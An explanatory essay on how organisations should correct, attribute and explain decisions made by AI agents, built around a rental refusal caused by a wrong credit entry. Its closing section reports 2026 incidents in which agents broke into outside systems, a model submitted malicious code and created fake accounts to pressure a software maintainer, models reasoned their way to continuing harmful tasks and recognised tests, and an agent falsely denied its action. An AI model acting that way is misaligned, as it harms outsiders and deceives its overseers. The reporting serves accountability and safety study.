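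Suppose the applicant persuades the credit agency to remove entry B. Her file is now correct, but the refusal still stands, and the tenant-screening system still reports it.

*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) studies this problem inside an agent's memory, where correcting a fact doesn't update the conclusions that the agent drew from it earlier. In its tests, only about a quarter of the conclusions that had depended on a fact needed repair after the correction. The same is true of decisions. Imagine three landlords who use the same formula and rent but different pass marks:

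| Pass mark | With entry B (50 points) | Without it (60 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | Accepted | Accepted |
| 60 | Refused | Accepted |
| 75 | Refused | Refused |

Only the landlord with a pass mark of 60 has to change the decision, but the one with a pass mark of 75 should still replace the stored 50 points with 60. If the applicant later earns another €750 a month, she gains 15 points and qualifies with 75. With the old total, the landlord would get 65 and wrongly refuse her. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* proves that recalculating every conclusion from all the facts behind it, in the right order, keeps the conclusions consistent through any number of corrections. The proof assumes fixed rules, correct calculations and known dependencies, so it would not cover a language model that judges applications freely.

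Between organisations, a correction has to travel in several steps:

1. The credit agency marks entry B as withdrawn, with the date and reason.
2. It notifies everyone who received the entry.
3. Each recipient finds the decisions that used it and recalculates them.
4. Anyone who changes a decision notifies the systems that received the old one.
5. Each recipient confirms what it has done, so that the applicant can find out where the refusal still stands.

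Article 19 of the GDPR covers part of this. A controller that corrects or erases personal data has to tell each recipient of the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and has to tell the person who the recipients are if they ask. But the article doesn't require the landlord to reconsider a decision based on the old data. He also can't carry out the third step unless his records link the refusal to entry B.

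Marking the entry as withdrawn is safer than deleting it, because old errors can return. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent whose memory wrongly placed it in a bathroom and recorded an unknown substance in an empty pot. When the agent saw that it was in a kitchen with an empty pot, it corrected the room but kept the false claim about the pot. Later the memory listed the wrong room again, and the claim about the pot disappeared without a correction. If the screening system deletes the refusal and then imports an old copy of its data, the refusal may reappear. A permanent mark lets the system detect that the copy is out of date.

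Agents may also fail to use a correction they receive. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identified failures to recover from an error or take up a correction in 3,046 logs. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), honest agents could keep relaying false evidence even after the agent that introduced it had left the group. The agency therefore can't assume that a corrected report has undone the damage, which is why the last step is to ask recipients to confirm.

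### What organisations want to see

For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed 10 practitioners and experts in companies expanding their use of agents, and drew on a survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance. The interviewees worried that their agent might deal with another company's agent, which might have unauthorised access to a fourth or fifth party. They wanted an inventory of agents, maps of which agents depend on which, and records of the reasoning steps and permissions behind each decision.

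In the survey, 76.1% of the executives rated audit trails of an agent's logic and sources as critical or highly critical, and 80.2% gave these ratings to safeguards that automatically block policy violations. Elsayed and Jones report that 40% rated human oversight of high-impact decisions "highly critical", but they don't report how many rated it "critical", so that figure isn't comparable with the others.

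Both authors work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and their recommendations resemble what such companies offer. They don't explain how they chose the participants, and they thank Credo AI's experts for their insights. The figures measure what executives say they want rather than what their companies have. The study didn't include people affected by agents' decisions, whose priorities may differ. For example, a map of dependencies might help stop a data leak without helping the applicant find entry B.

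### Finding the agent and step responsible

The source of a failure can be hard to find even with a complete log. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) created the Who&When benchmark from 184 failures of multi-agent systems. Three experts looked for the earliest mistake in each run whose correction would have made the run succeed. They spent 84 hours in total, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. The best automated methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%.

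Scores have since risen considerably. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested more recent models by simply asking them. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, built a specialised method, EMFA, that maps how information flows between steps, picks up to four suspects, and asks a model which correction would have prevented the failure. The benchmark has one set of mostly short runs from automatically generated systems and another of longer runs from a hand-built system:

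| Method | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| EMFA, using GPT-4o | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

Asking a recent model now works about as well as a specialised method built on an old one. The small gaps between recent models mean little because, judging by the percentages, Zheng and colleagues used only 28 of the long runs. Opus 4.8 identified the correct step in only one more run than Opus 5. Stronger models have since appeared and may do better. But a method that names the wrong step in more than half of long runs can only suggest where an investigator might look.

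The task is difficult partly because the right answer can be unclear. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), experts working separately had agreement scores of 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports agreement of 0.91 for runs that averaged 29 steps but 0.67 for coding runs that averaged 120. *DoVer* (2025) re-examined Who&When's labels and concluded that uncertainty in them was a major reason why models seemed to get the answer wrong. Some answers counted as errors in the table may therefore be defensible.

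High scores can mislead too. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark whose makers create failures by inserting an error into a run. In one group of runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the inserted error. Always choosing the last step with reasoning was therefore right 99.7% of the time, while GPT-4.1, which read the log, was right 58.8% of the time. Models trained on these runs scored almost perfectly, then lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error. On another benchmark, blaming every agent scored about as well as GPT-4.1 on a measure that gives partial credit, but it named exactly the right set of agents in only 1.5% of cases, compared with 20.7% for GPT-4.1.

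These benchmarks also give the investigator one log of the whole run, but in the rental case the landlord and the credit agency have separate logs. The landlord might identify the credit report as the source of the problem from his log, but he can't find the name search, because his log doesn't include that step.

### Many hands

Finding the step that caused a refusal doesn't settle who should answer for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) draws on Helen Nissenbaum's account of the "many hands" problem, in which many people and organisations contribute to a computer system and the most visible cause of a harm may be far from the important choice. Here the visible cause is the landlord's scoring rule, but the important choice may have been an engineer's decision to let the agency's agent search without a date of birth.

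The problem also lets each participant plausibly blame another, as *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes in AI supply chains. The landlord can point to the report, the agency can point to the landlord's rule, and the screening company can say that it only repeated a true statement. Each of these defences is partly right. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), EU law doesn't fully solve this, because third parties that build or maintain tools for agents often fall outside the AI Act's categories.

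One answer is to divide responsibility among the parties. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests dividing it according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. Rana (2026), in *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences*, adds exclusive access to evidence, arguing that a company's responsibility should grow with its control over the records people need to challenge a decision. On these criteria, the credit agency bears most of the responsibility for entry B, because it controlled the search and alone could see how weak the match was. The landlord is responsible for basing the decision on an unchecked entry. The screening company had little chance of preventing the refusal, but its responsibility grows once someone tells it that the refusal was wrong.

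### Agents that answer to one another

The landlord's agent might have caught the mistake by asking how the agency had matched entry B. After learning that only the name matched, it could have requested a search with the date of birth. The exchange might take seconds and would happen before the refusal, when a mistake is easiest to correct.

Cranefield and Oren want agents to be able to hold such conversations. They point out that an agent that expects questions has to decide beforehand what information to keep. They also argue that a rational agent would put more effort into tasks it might have to answer for, and that it could point to circumstances beyond its control if it failed. They note that accountability can also make people overcautious.

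Tomašev and colleagues make a similar point about the agents that receive requests. They warn that in a long chain each agent may carry out any request that isn't plainly forbidden, becoming an "unthinking router". They want agents to challenge ambiguous requests or ask a human to check them, but not so often that people start approving everything without reading it.

Both papers are proposals, and neither tests whether agents would ask the right questions. The reasons an agent gives for its decision may not match its actual reasons, so the agency's agent should answer from its search log rather than try to reconstruct what it did. The agent that asks must then act on the answer. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) examines why errors persist even when the receiving agent has enough evidence to correct them.

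### What contracts can and cannot secure

A contract is the landlord's most direct way to get evidence from the credit agency. It could require the agency to send the source and match details of every entry, keep its logs for as long as an applicant can bring a challenge, answer questions within a few days, and report corrections. It could also make the agency pay for losses its mistakes cause. The landlord's contract with the screening company could require that company to accept updates and pass them on. But a small landlord will probably have to accept a large agency's standard terms.

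Tomašev and colleagues explain that if A hires B and B hires C, A normally has no contract with C, so it can neither monitor C directly nor hold it liable. B may not even want A to know who C is. In the rental case, the landlord can't demand the records of the phone company that reported the missed payment. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B should check C's work and send A a signed statement of the result. The signature would show who made the statement but not whether it is correct, so A would still have to judge how well B checks its suppliers, perhaps with the help of an outside certifier.

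The landlord can't use a contract to escape his duty to explain the refusal, although one may help him recover the cost of getting it wrong. A contract also can't restore a log that the agency has already deleted. The applicant isn't a party to any of these agreements, so she usually can't enforce them unless they give her that right.

Time limits can also work against the applicant. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a supplier put down a deposit that it could lose if its client successfully challenges the work within an agreed period. After that, the supplier's only penalty for an error would be damage to its reputation. A landlord who has let the flat to someone else has little reason to challenge the credit report, and the applicant may not discover the namesake's payment until the period is over.

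## Writing the explanation and handling a challenge

Whether the applicant discovers the namesake's payment depends largely on the landlord's letter. He may have a full decision record and a tested list of reasons, but she sees only what he puts in the letter, so he has to include enough for her to spot a mistake that he cannot see himself.

### What regulators and consumer groups ask for

The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, published guidance on explaining AI decisions in May 2020, according to Hackston (2021), in *Reflecting on the first year of the ‘Explaining decisions made with AI’*. One part of it, the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, describes six types of explanation:

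| Type | What it tells the person | In the rental case |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Why the system reached this result | 50 points, below the pass mark of 60 |
| Responsibility | Who runs the system and who can review the decision | The landlord, and whoever handles his reviews |
| Data | Which data went into the decision, and from where | Her payslip and the credit agency's report |
| Fairness | Whether the system treats people equitably | Whether someone of another nationality with the same file would get the same answer |
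| Safety and performance | How accurate and reliable the system is | How often the agency's reports include a stranger's entries |
| Impact | What the decision means for her | She loses the flat, and a tenant-screening system records the refusal |

Each type can cover how the organisation designed and runs the system, or what happened in one case. The ICO does not expect everyone to receive all six types. The applicant most needs the data explanation, because even a perfect explanation of the rationale would not reveal the false entry behind "two missed payments".

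The ICO's draft of March 2026, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), is stricter about fully automated decisions (ADM means automated decision-making). Under the draft, an organisation must explain the actual outcome and cannot just repeat its privacy notice. It should say whether another organisation's data influenced the decision, and it must tell people how they can challenge the result. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO was also collecting evidence on AI agents for a statutory code until 20 November (Rijo, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, 2026), so the expectations for agents may change.

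Austria's social affairs ministry commissioned *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual for companies by the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center. Article 86 of the AI Act probably has no practical effect until December 2027, but companies can already use much of the manual's procedure for GDPR requests. If someone asks for an explanation without naming a law, the company should answer under both the AI Act and the GDPR. If it believes Article 86 does not apply, it should still reply and say why. A full reply covers the data, the main criteria and their weights, the effects on the person, and whether the AI system's contribution was low, medium or high. It also covers whether a human could have corrected the result, and whether anyone did.

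The AI Act sets no deadline for this reply, so the manual uses the GDPR's one-month limit. The reply should be free of charge, and spoken if the person prefers. The manual adds that companies often ignore requests for information or answer them improperly, and that breaches of Article 86 carry no direct penalty.

In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks the EU to issue guidelines with three main demands. Companies should explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. A company that thinks it owes no explanation should give its reasons within a short, fixed time. People should also have a clear route from an explanation to a complaint, so the explanation has to help them recognise breaches such as poor data or missing human oversight.

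The first demand seems the most important, because someone who reads "insufficient income" has little reason to ask for more. Voluntary practice is also discouraging. Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports what the regulator found at more than 30 employers that use automated recruitment tools. Many did not give candidates transparent information, and employers did not consistently ensure that candidates could challenge a decision.

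### The minimum content of a letter

A letter that meets most of these demands would include at least:

- what the organisation decided, and when
- the agent's part in the decision, and any human's
- the facts the agent used, with the source of each
- the deciding reasons
- what the agent assumed without checking
- what would have changed the result
- what the organisation does not know
- how to challenge the decision, and how to correct the facts

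Neither the ICO's guidance nor the Austrian manual clearly calls for a list of unchecked assumptions about the person's file. Those assumptions come from the decision record.

"The deciding reasons" has to mean all of them, because a letter that gives only one, even a true one, can lead someone to a second refusal. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for US public housing that has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a suitable home. Either fact alone disqualifies the family, but a language model explained only that the assets were too high. If the family reduces its assets and applies again, the housing authority will refuse it because of the home.

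Arunkumar V defines a reason as a smallest set of facts that guarantees refusal. If C is the set of facts that the letter names and the person may change, then

changing facts in C can reverse the refusal ⇔ C contains at least one fact from every reason

The family's two reasons are {assets} and {home}, so a letter that names only the assets is incomplete. Arunkumar V tested explanations from 20 models on seven sets of rules, including US rules on food assistance and student aid. Where several rules applied, the leading models named enough facts in 92% to 99% of cases and the smallest models in 23% to 70%. With four or more independent reasons, even the leading models averaged 84%. Asking a model what the person should change hardly helped, but asking it to list every rule that caused the refusal raised the weaker models' success rates by 14 to 61 percentage points. The test cases were artificial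 combinations of facts, so these rates don't show how often models would succeed with real applicants.

### Two letters to the applicant

Here is a poor letter of a familiar kind:

> Thank you for your interest in the flat. After careful consideration, we are unable to offer you the tenancy because of insufficient income. This decision is final. We wish you every success in your search.

And here is a better one:

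> **We have refused your application for the flat at €1,000 a month.** An AI agent made this decision on 3 March, and no person has reviewed it. You needed 60 points and got 50: your income of €2,400 a month (from your February payslip) added 48, your credit score of 55 added 22, and two missed payments took off 20. The credit agency gave us your credit score and listed the missed payments as an electricity bill last October (entry A) and a phone bill this January (entry B). **Are both of these yours?** We assumed so and did not check, and we do not know how the agency matched them to you. They may also have lowered your credit score. With one missed payment instead of two, you would have got the flat. An income of €2,900 or a credit score of 80 would also have been enough. If anything here is wrong, you can call or email our lettings manager, who can change the decision, and send any evidence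 you have. We will keep the flat free until 10 March. To correct the agency's file, you can write to its disputes desk and quote "entry B". You can also complain to the data protection authority.

"Insufficient income" is not strictly false, since another €500 a month would have got her to 60. It also passes Arunkumar V's test, because changing her income could reverse the refusal, but that test doesn't measure whether the refusal was right. Nothing in the poor letter points her to the false entry. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* also warns that organisations allowed to pick a convenient reason could hide discrimination behind an innocuous one.

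The better letter lists the missed payments separately because she might not question a total of two but would probably notice a phone bill from a company she has never used. It also states that nobody checked the entries, so she knows the landlord has no evidence against her beyond the agency's report.

The line about her credit score is there because one input can contain another. In a credit model from *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026), past defaults ranked sixteenth of 17 factors, but they also fed into the loan grade, which ranked second. A letter based on that ranking would leave out the defaults and be, in Pratama and Tseng's words, "accurate about the model and still misleading about the decision".

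In the weaker letter, "After careful consideration" suggests that a person read her application, so she may think the rules on automated decisions don't apply. "This decision is final" discourages a challenge she may have a legal right to make. The better letter names someone who can change the result and tells her separately how to correct the agency's file.

### Timing, language and layers

Some of this information is more useful before the decision. The ICO's *Task 6* advises organisations to explain in advance how they make decisions and who is responsible, then give the specific reasons afterwards. The landlord could go further and send the applicant the two entries before the agent scores her, asking, "Are both of these yours?" That might delay the decision by a day, but it could prevent the refusal.

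A one-month deadline for answering an objection is too long when someone else may rent the flat next week. The ICO's draft says that how an organisation hears objections should depend partly on how long people have to reverse or limit the effects. For the landlord, that means answering within days and keeping the flat free in the meantime. If he can't keep it free, he should say so in the letter.

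The ICO also recommends layering the explanation, with the most relevant information first and more detail behind a link or on a second page. The applicant's second layer could hold the full formula and the relevant part of the decision record, and a third could describe how the landlord tests the agent. Layering can hide the one line that matters, so anything that only the applicant can check belongs in the first layer.

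The letter should use everyday words. If she reads another language better, she should get a translation, and the landlord should check its figures and assumptions as carefully as the original's. The ICO reminds organisations that the UK's Equality Act requires them to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, which could mean large print, a phone call or a file that works with a screen reader. It also advises treating the explanation as the start of a conversation with a competent person.

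### When a language model writes the letter

A landlord with many applicants will want a language model to turn each record into prose. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that models doing this can over-interpret findings, leave out causes, or invent them.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured how often models correctly say whether a factor helped or hurt the person. They gave five models the figures behind 400 adverse decisions, some of them hypothetical, about loans, promotions, remedial classes and law school places. For each case, the model received the three most important factors and the direction of each one's effect. GPT-4o mini described the direction correctly for 71% of the factors and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 98.6%. Even at Claude's rate, about 4 in 100 letters would get the direction of at least one of the three factors wrong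 if the errors were independent.

In 86% of the mistakes, the model gave a fact in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. In one dataset, having one to five years of work experience counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini counted it against them in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because it treated longer experience as better. When all the main factors were favourable, two models made up problems, telling students who had never failed a class that their records showed past difficulties.

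Extra information can also distort a letter. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew law school applicants' race, it added a disclaimer that race had played no part for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white ones. The disclaimers used up space in letters limited to 250 words. Non-white applicants' letters mentioned 15% of the less important factors, compared with 28% when the model didn't know their race. A landlord should therefore give the writing model only what the letter needs. However, withholding race or sex did not fix the factual errors and made some of them more common.

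These models are no longer the best available, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. The landlord still needs to check each letter.

### Checking the letter against the record

Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks:

- Membership: every factor in the letter appears in the material the model received.
- Direction: the letter correctly states whether each factor helped or hurt.
- Coverage: the letter mentions the most important factor.

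They applied these three checks to a letter by a very small model about someone who wanted to borrow a full year's income. The letter blamed the borrower's age, income and business plans, which had all lowered the estimated risk, and never mentioned the main factor, the size of the loan. It failed all three checks. This single case can't show how often such letters go wrong. If a letter fails, Pratama and Tseng recommend sending one from a fixed template instead.

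A model can also correct a failed draft. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026), a model extracted each factor's rank, direction and value from a draft, and ordinary software compared them with the source figures. The model then rewrote the draft. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, two revisions reduced faulty drafts from 30 in 100 to 3. He and Martens deliberately started with a weak set of drafts, which left plenty of room for improvement. When they added an agent to improve the style, the factors' order of importance became less accurate on four of the five datasets, so the factual check should come after any polishing.

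A draft letter to the applicant might say, "Your income and credit score added 70 points, but you missed two payments, which took away 20." This passes all three checks, but it states the agency's report about her as fact and omits the warning that nobody checked whose payments they were. The landlord therefore needs a fourth check to confirm that the letter presents every assumption in the record as an assumption and gives the source of every fact.

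A fifth check is to run any suggested change through the rule. When Arunkumar V asked 13 models to explain refusals to the people concerned, the specific changes they proposed worked in only 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. The landlord can test "one missed payment instead of two" with one calculation. For rules that software can't easily run, he could ask a second model whether acting on the explanation would work. When asked that question, the best model separated good explanations from bad ones almost perfectly, whereas models asked whether the stated reasons were correct approved nearly every explanation.

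None of this is necessary for a rule as simple as the landlord's, because a template can fill in the three amounts and the list of entries. A language model could still help with translation or follow-up questions.

### From objection to repair

Suppose the applicant replies the same day with a letter from the phone company saying it has never had an account in her name. Someone then has to correct the record, rerun the decision, review it and repair the damage.

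The agency may take a month to correct its file, but the landlord doesn't have to wait. He can accept the phone company's letter as evidence, mark entry B as disputed in his own record, and decide without counting that entry.

The landlord should rerun the decision with the saved inputs and the same version of the rule, removing only entry B. The applicant then gets 60 points. If she had fallen just short, he would also need a new credit score from the agency. An agent that judges applications without a fixed rule might still refuse her by chance, as it did in 4 of the 20 invented test runs. With such an agent, the landlord should therefore set the number of reruns in advance and have a person make the final decision.

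Under the ICO's draft, the reviewer should have the training and authority to change the result, see all the original data, and consider any new evidence. A reviewer who only reruns the formula on the old file will get 50 points again and uphold the mistake. A good reviewer can also weigh things that the formula ignores. The landlord should record how the reviewer reached the decision, and the applicant should get an answer that deals with her evidence. Routine spot checks do not satisfy this duty, because the applicant has the right to request a review when she chooses. The draft allows one month for a reply and up to two more for complex or multiple requests.

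The ICO says that if reviewers regularly reverse an agent's decisions, the system itself may have a problem. But few reversals don't show that the system works well, because people who get letters like the poor one may not know what to challenge.

The ICO's draft covers how to review decisions but not how to undo their effects. If the flat is still free, the landlord can offer it to her. If someone else has signed the lease, he could offer her the next comparable flat without a new application and refund the cost of her first application. Either way, he should withdraw the refusal from the tenant-screening system and tell her when he has. The Austrian manual notes that the GDPR also provides for compensation, though she may need a court to decide whether the landlord or the agency owes it. If the landlord upholds the refusal, she can take his letter to the data protection authority. BEUC's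 proposal would create a similar second step under the AI Act.

### What the letter may leave out

The Austrian manual says that an explanation may include third parties' personal data only in aggregated or statistical form. If the applicant asks why someone else got the flat, the landlord can say that every accepted applicant had at least 60 points, but he can't show her the other person's payslip.

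Entry B also turns out to be a third party's data, but the landlord can't leave it out without hiding the error. He can limit the harm by giving only the type of bill and the month, not the amount, account number or address. That is enough for her to recognise a payment that isn't hers. Once the agency has confirmed the mistake, it should tell her that the entry belongs to someone else without saying who.

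Security can also justify withholding reasons. Arunkumar V points out that listing every reason for blocking access to a computer system can help an attacker find a way in. For benefits, the case for disclosure is stronger, since an applicant who learns only one of three reasons may lose months to repeated refusals. Arunkumar V recommends that explanations of eligibility decisions name every reason or at least say that there is more than one.

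It is useful to separate facts about the person from details of how the system detects wrongdoing. An Uber driver accused of a needless detour has to know which trip raised the suspicion, but not how many extra kilometres trigger an alert. A decision record may also contain passwords or internal addresses, which do not belong in a letter. The landlord's scoring rule contains no such details, so he could hardly refuse to explain it on security grounds. According to the Austrian manual, trade secrets do not justify withholding everything either. Under the CJEU's ruling, an authority or court settles disputes about them.

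### Rules that applicants could game

Organisations also worry that people who know a rule will exploit it. People can do this when the rule uses inputs that let them raise their score without changing anything the landlord cares about. When the easiest way to score better is to become a more reliable tenant, disclosing the rule encourages real improvement.

| Input | Real improvement | Manipulation | Protection |
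|---|---|---|---|
| Income: €500 more adds 10 points | Work more hours or find a better-paid job | Forge a payslip | Confirm the income with the employer |
| Credit score: 25 more adds 10 points | Pay off debts | Pay off a card with a private loan that the agency can't see | Ask about other debts, or give the score less weight |
| Missed payments: one fewer adds 10 points | Pay bills on time | Dispute a genuine entry so that it stops counting | Ask for evidence and settle disputes quickly |
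| Rent: €827 instead of €1,000 adds 10 points | Choose a cheaper flat | Hardly possible | None needed |

Keeping the rule secret does little to prevent forged payslips. Applicants already know that landlords want tenants with good incomes, so a forger can pick a high figure without knowing the rule. With the exact rule, the forger mainly learns that €2,900 is enough. Confirming the income with the employer works whether or not the rule is public.

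False disputes are a more serious danger, and the better letter is partly the cause. If the landlord disregards any entry that an applicant disputes, someone who really missed two payments can deny one and get the flat. But if he counts every entry despite the dispute, the applicant can't clear her name. Asking for evidence is a reasonable compromise, provided he accepts things she can get, such as a bank statement or a letter from the phone company. If the company doesn't reply, it is hard for her to prove that she never had an account, so the agency should then have to show how it matched the entry to her.

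Some rules stop working once people know them. Suppose a landlord's AI agent, which judges applications without set criteria, favours covering letters that mention "a long-term home". If the landlord disclosed this, every applicant would use the phrase and it would no longer help him choose between them. That is a reason to remove the phrase's influence, because it was never good evidence of who would pay the rent.

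The better letter reveals the landlord's formula in any case, because the applicant can divide the points for each factor by her own figure for that factor to get its weight. For example, 48 points divided by her income ratio of 2.4 gives a weight of 20. If the landlord explains refusals properly, he needs a rule that still works when applicants know it.

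## Telling people harmed by an agent they never dealt with

The landlord's agent might also harm someone outside the case. Suppose it overwrites a stranger's credit record, marking a loan she repaid as unpaid, and she loses a mortgage offer. She has never heard of the landlord, so before she can ask why, someone has to tell her that the agent changed her record.

Several organisations had to deal with this in 2026, after agents they were testing or training acted on other people's systems. Each organisation found the problem in its own records, and the people affected relied on that organisation to tell them.

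### Who told whom, and when

On 19 June, an agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI learned of it.

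The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard after nine days. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted at a parliamentary hearing that the agency might never have known without the email.

The passages of the email that Information Age quotes describe what the model reached and report no evidence that it accessed patient-level records, deleted data or kept a way back in. A security team needs this information, but the passages don't explain why an agent with a research task broke into a website. OpenAI followed with a public apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), on 28 September.

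Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had waited to understand more of the facts, and that it had since learned to inform people even with partial information. The government's inquiry, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, found both the timing and method of the disclosure inadequate.

Anthropic moved faster once it started looking. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, it began reviewing its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, found three incidents by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. In its first public account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic promised an update if any details changed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later added a fourth, older incident that the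 first search had missed.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | When it told the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Medicare statistics website | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Anthropic: three organisations | April or later | By 24 July | 27 July |
| Anthropic: fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September |

A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have shortened OpenAI's delay by a few weeks. It would barely have helped the organisation that Anthropic's model entered in April, because nearly all of the delay in telling it came before anyone looked.

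When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking abilities, agents acted against real people or organisations without permission in 10 of 122 test runs. AISI's security team noticed suspicious traffic on 28 July, and AISI published a report a week later (Bot Mutiny, *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*, 2026). In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code (AISI, 2026).

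The project did not accept the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but AISI ran the test itself, and the maintainer might count the deception as a harm.

### Reconstructing the reasons

Investigators begin with transcripts, the saved text of what an agent read, wrote and did. Finding the relevant ones can take a lot of work. Anthropic first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, but it missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet use and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents, and it was spending over $500,000 a day on its own review.

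These figures matter to an outsider because "we found no evidence" is only as reliable as the search behind it. Anthropic could have made that statement honestly after its first scan, but it would have been wrong for the owner of the fourth system.

A transcript also contains the agent's stated reasons, which may not be the real ones. Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were simulated characters in the exercise. If it attacked the maintainer because it believed he was simulated, giving the agent clearer information would have protected him.

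Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident with the facts changed. An agent on a long task periodically writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The AISI researchers took a summary from just before the malicious submission and proceeded as follows:

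1. They added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet connection was real.
2. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program invented the responses to its actions, so nothing reached the real internet.
3. Separately, they gave the model the same edited summary and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

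With about four of the 16 additions, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But even with all 16, it went ahead with the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it went ahead in 3 of 25 runs.

"The model thought the maintainer was simulated" is a poor explanation to give the maintainer, because correcting that belief changed the model's answers, whereas a prohibition usually changed its actions. This suggests that the lack of a clear instruction made more difference to what the model did than the lack of a fact. The inference is limited because a prohibition might also make a model suspect that someone is testing its conduct, and because such instructions normally come from the user or operator, not from the agent's own summary.

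The gap between answers and actions wasn't unique to Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently continued the attack in situations where they answered, when asked, that it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap in just three models.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined models' arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and identified 15 kinds that they considered clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. Mythos 5 produced more of them than less capable models from the same company, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

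Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model too strongly for finishing tasks. They acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect, because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model. Much of the other evidence comes from the models' own reasoning and answers, which nobody can fully verify. ABC News reported in October 2026 that an OpenAI agent had falsely denied its own action, so an investigator who only questions the agent may not even learn what happened.

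A replay can also fail if the model recognises that it is a replay. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment for that reason. In a second experiment, with 100 simulated hacking exercises, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the results it received as fabricated in 89% of runs. In the same experiment, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or fewer. The newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that the exercise was testing their alignment (whether they act as intended). A software maintainer can therefore take the result as evidence that the incident was not a fluke, but not as proof that newer models have stopped behaving this way.

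The organisation's part in an incident is easier to establish than the model's. AISI had deliberately switched internet access on and safeguards off, and it admitted that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour. In Anthropic's four incidents, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security as well as two problems in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

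An explanation to an outsider should cover both the configuration that let the agent reach her and what the model did with that access. If it covers only the model, the incident sounds like bad luck, even though people connected the agent to the internet.

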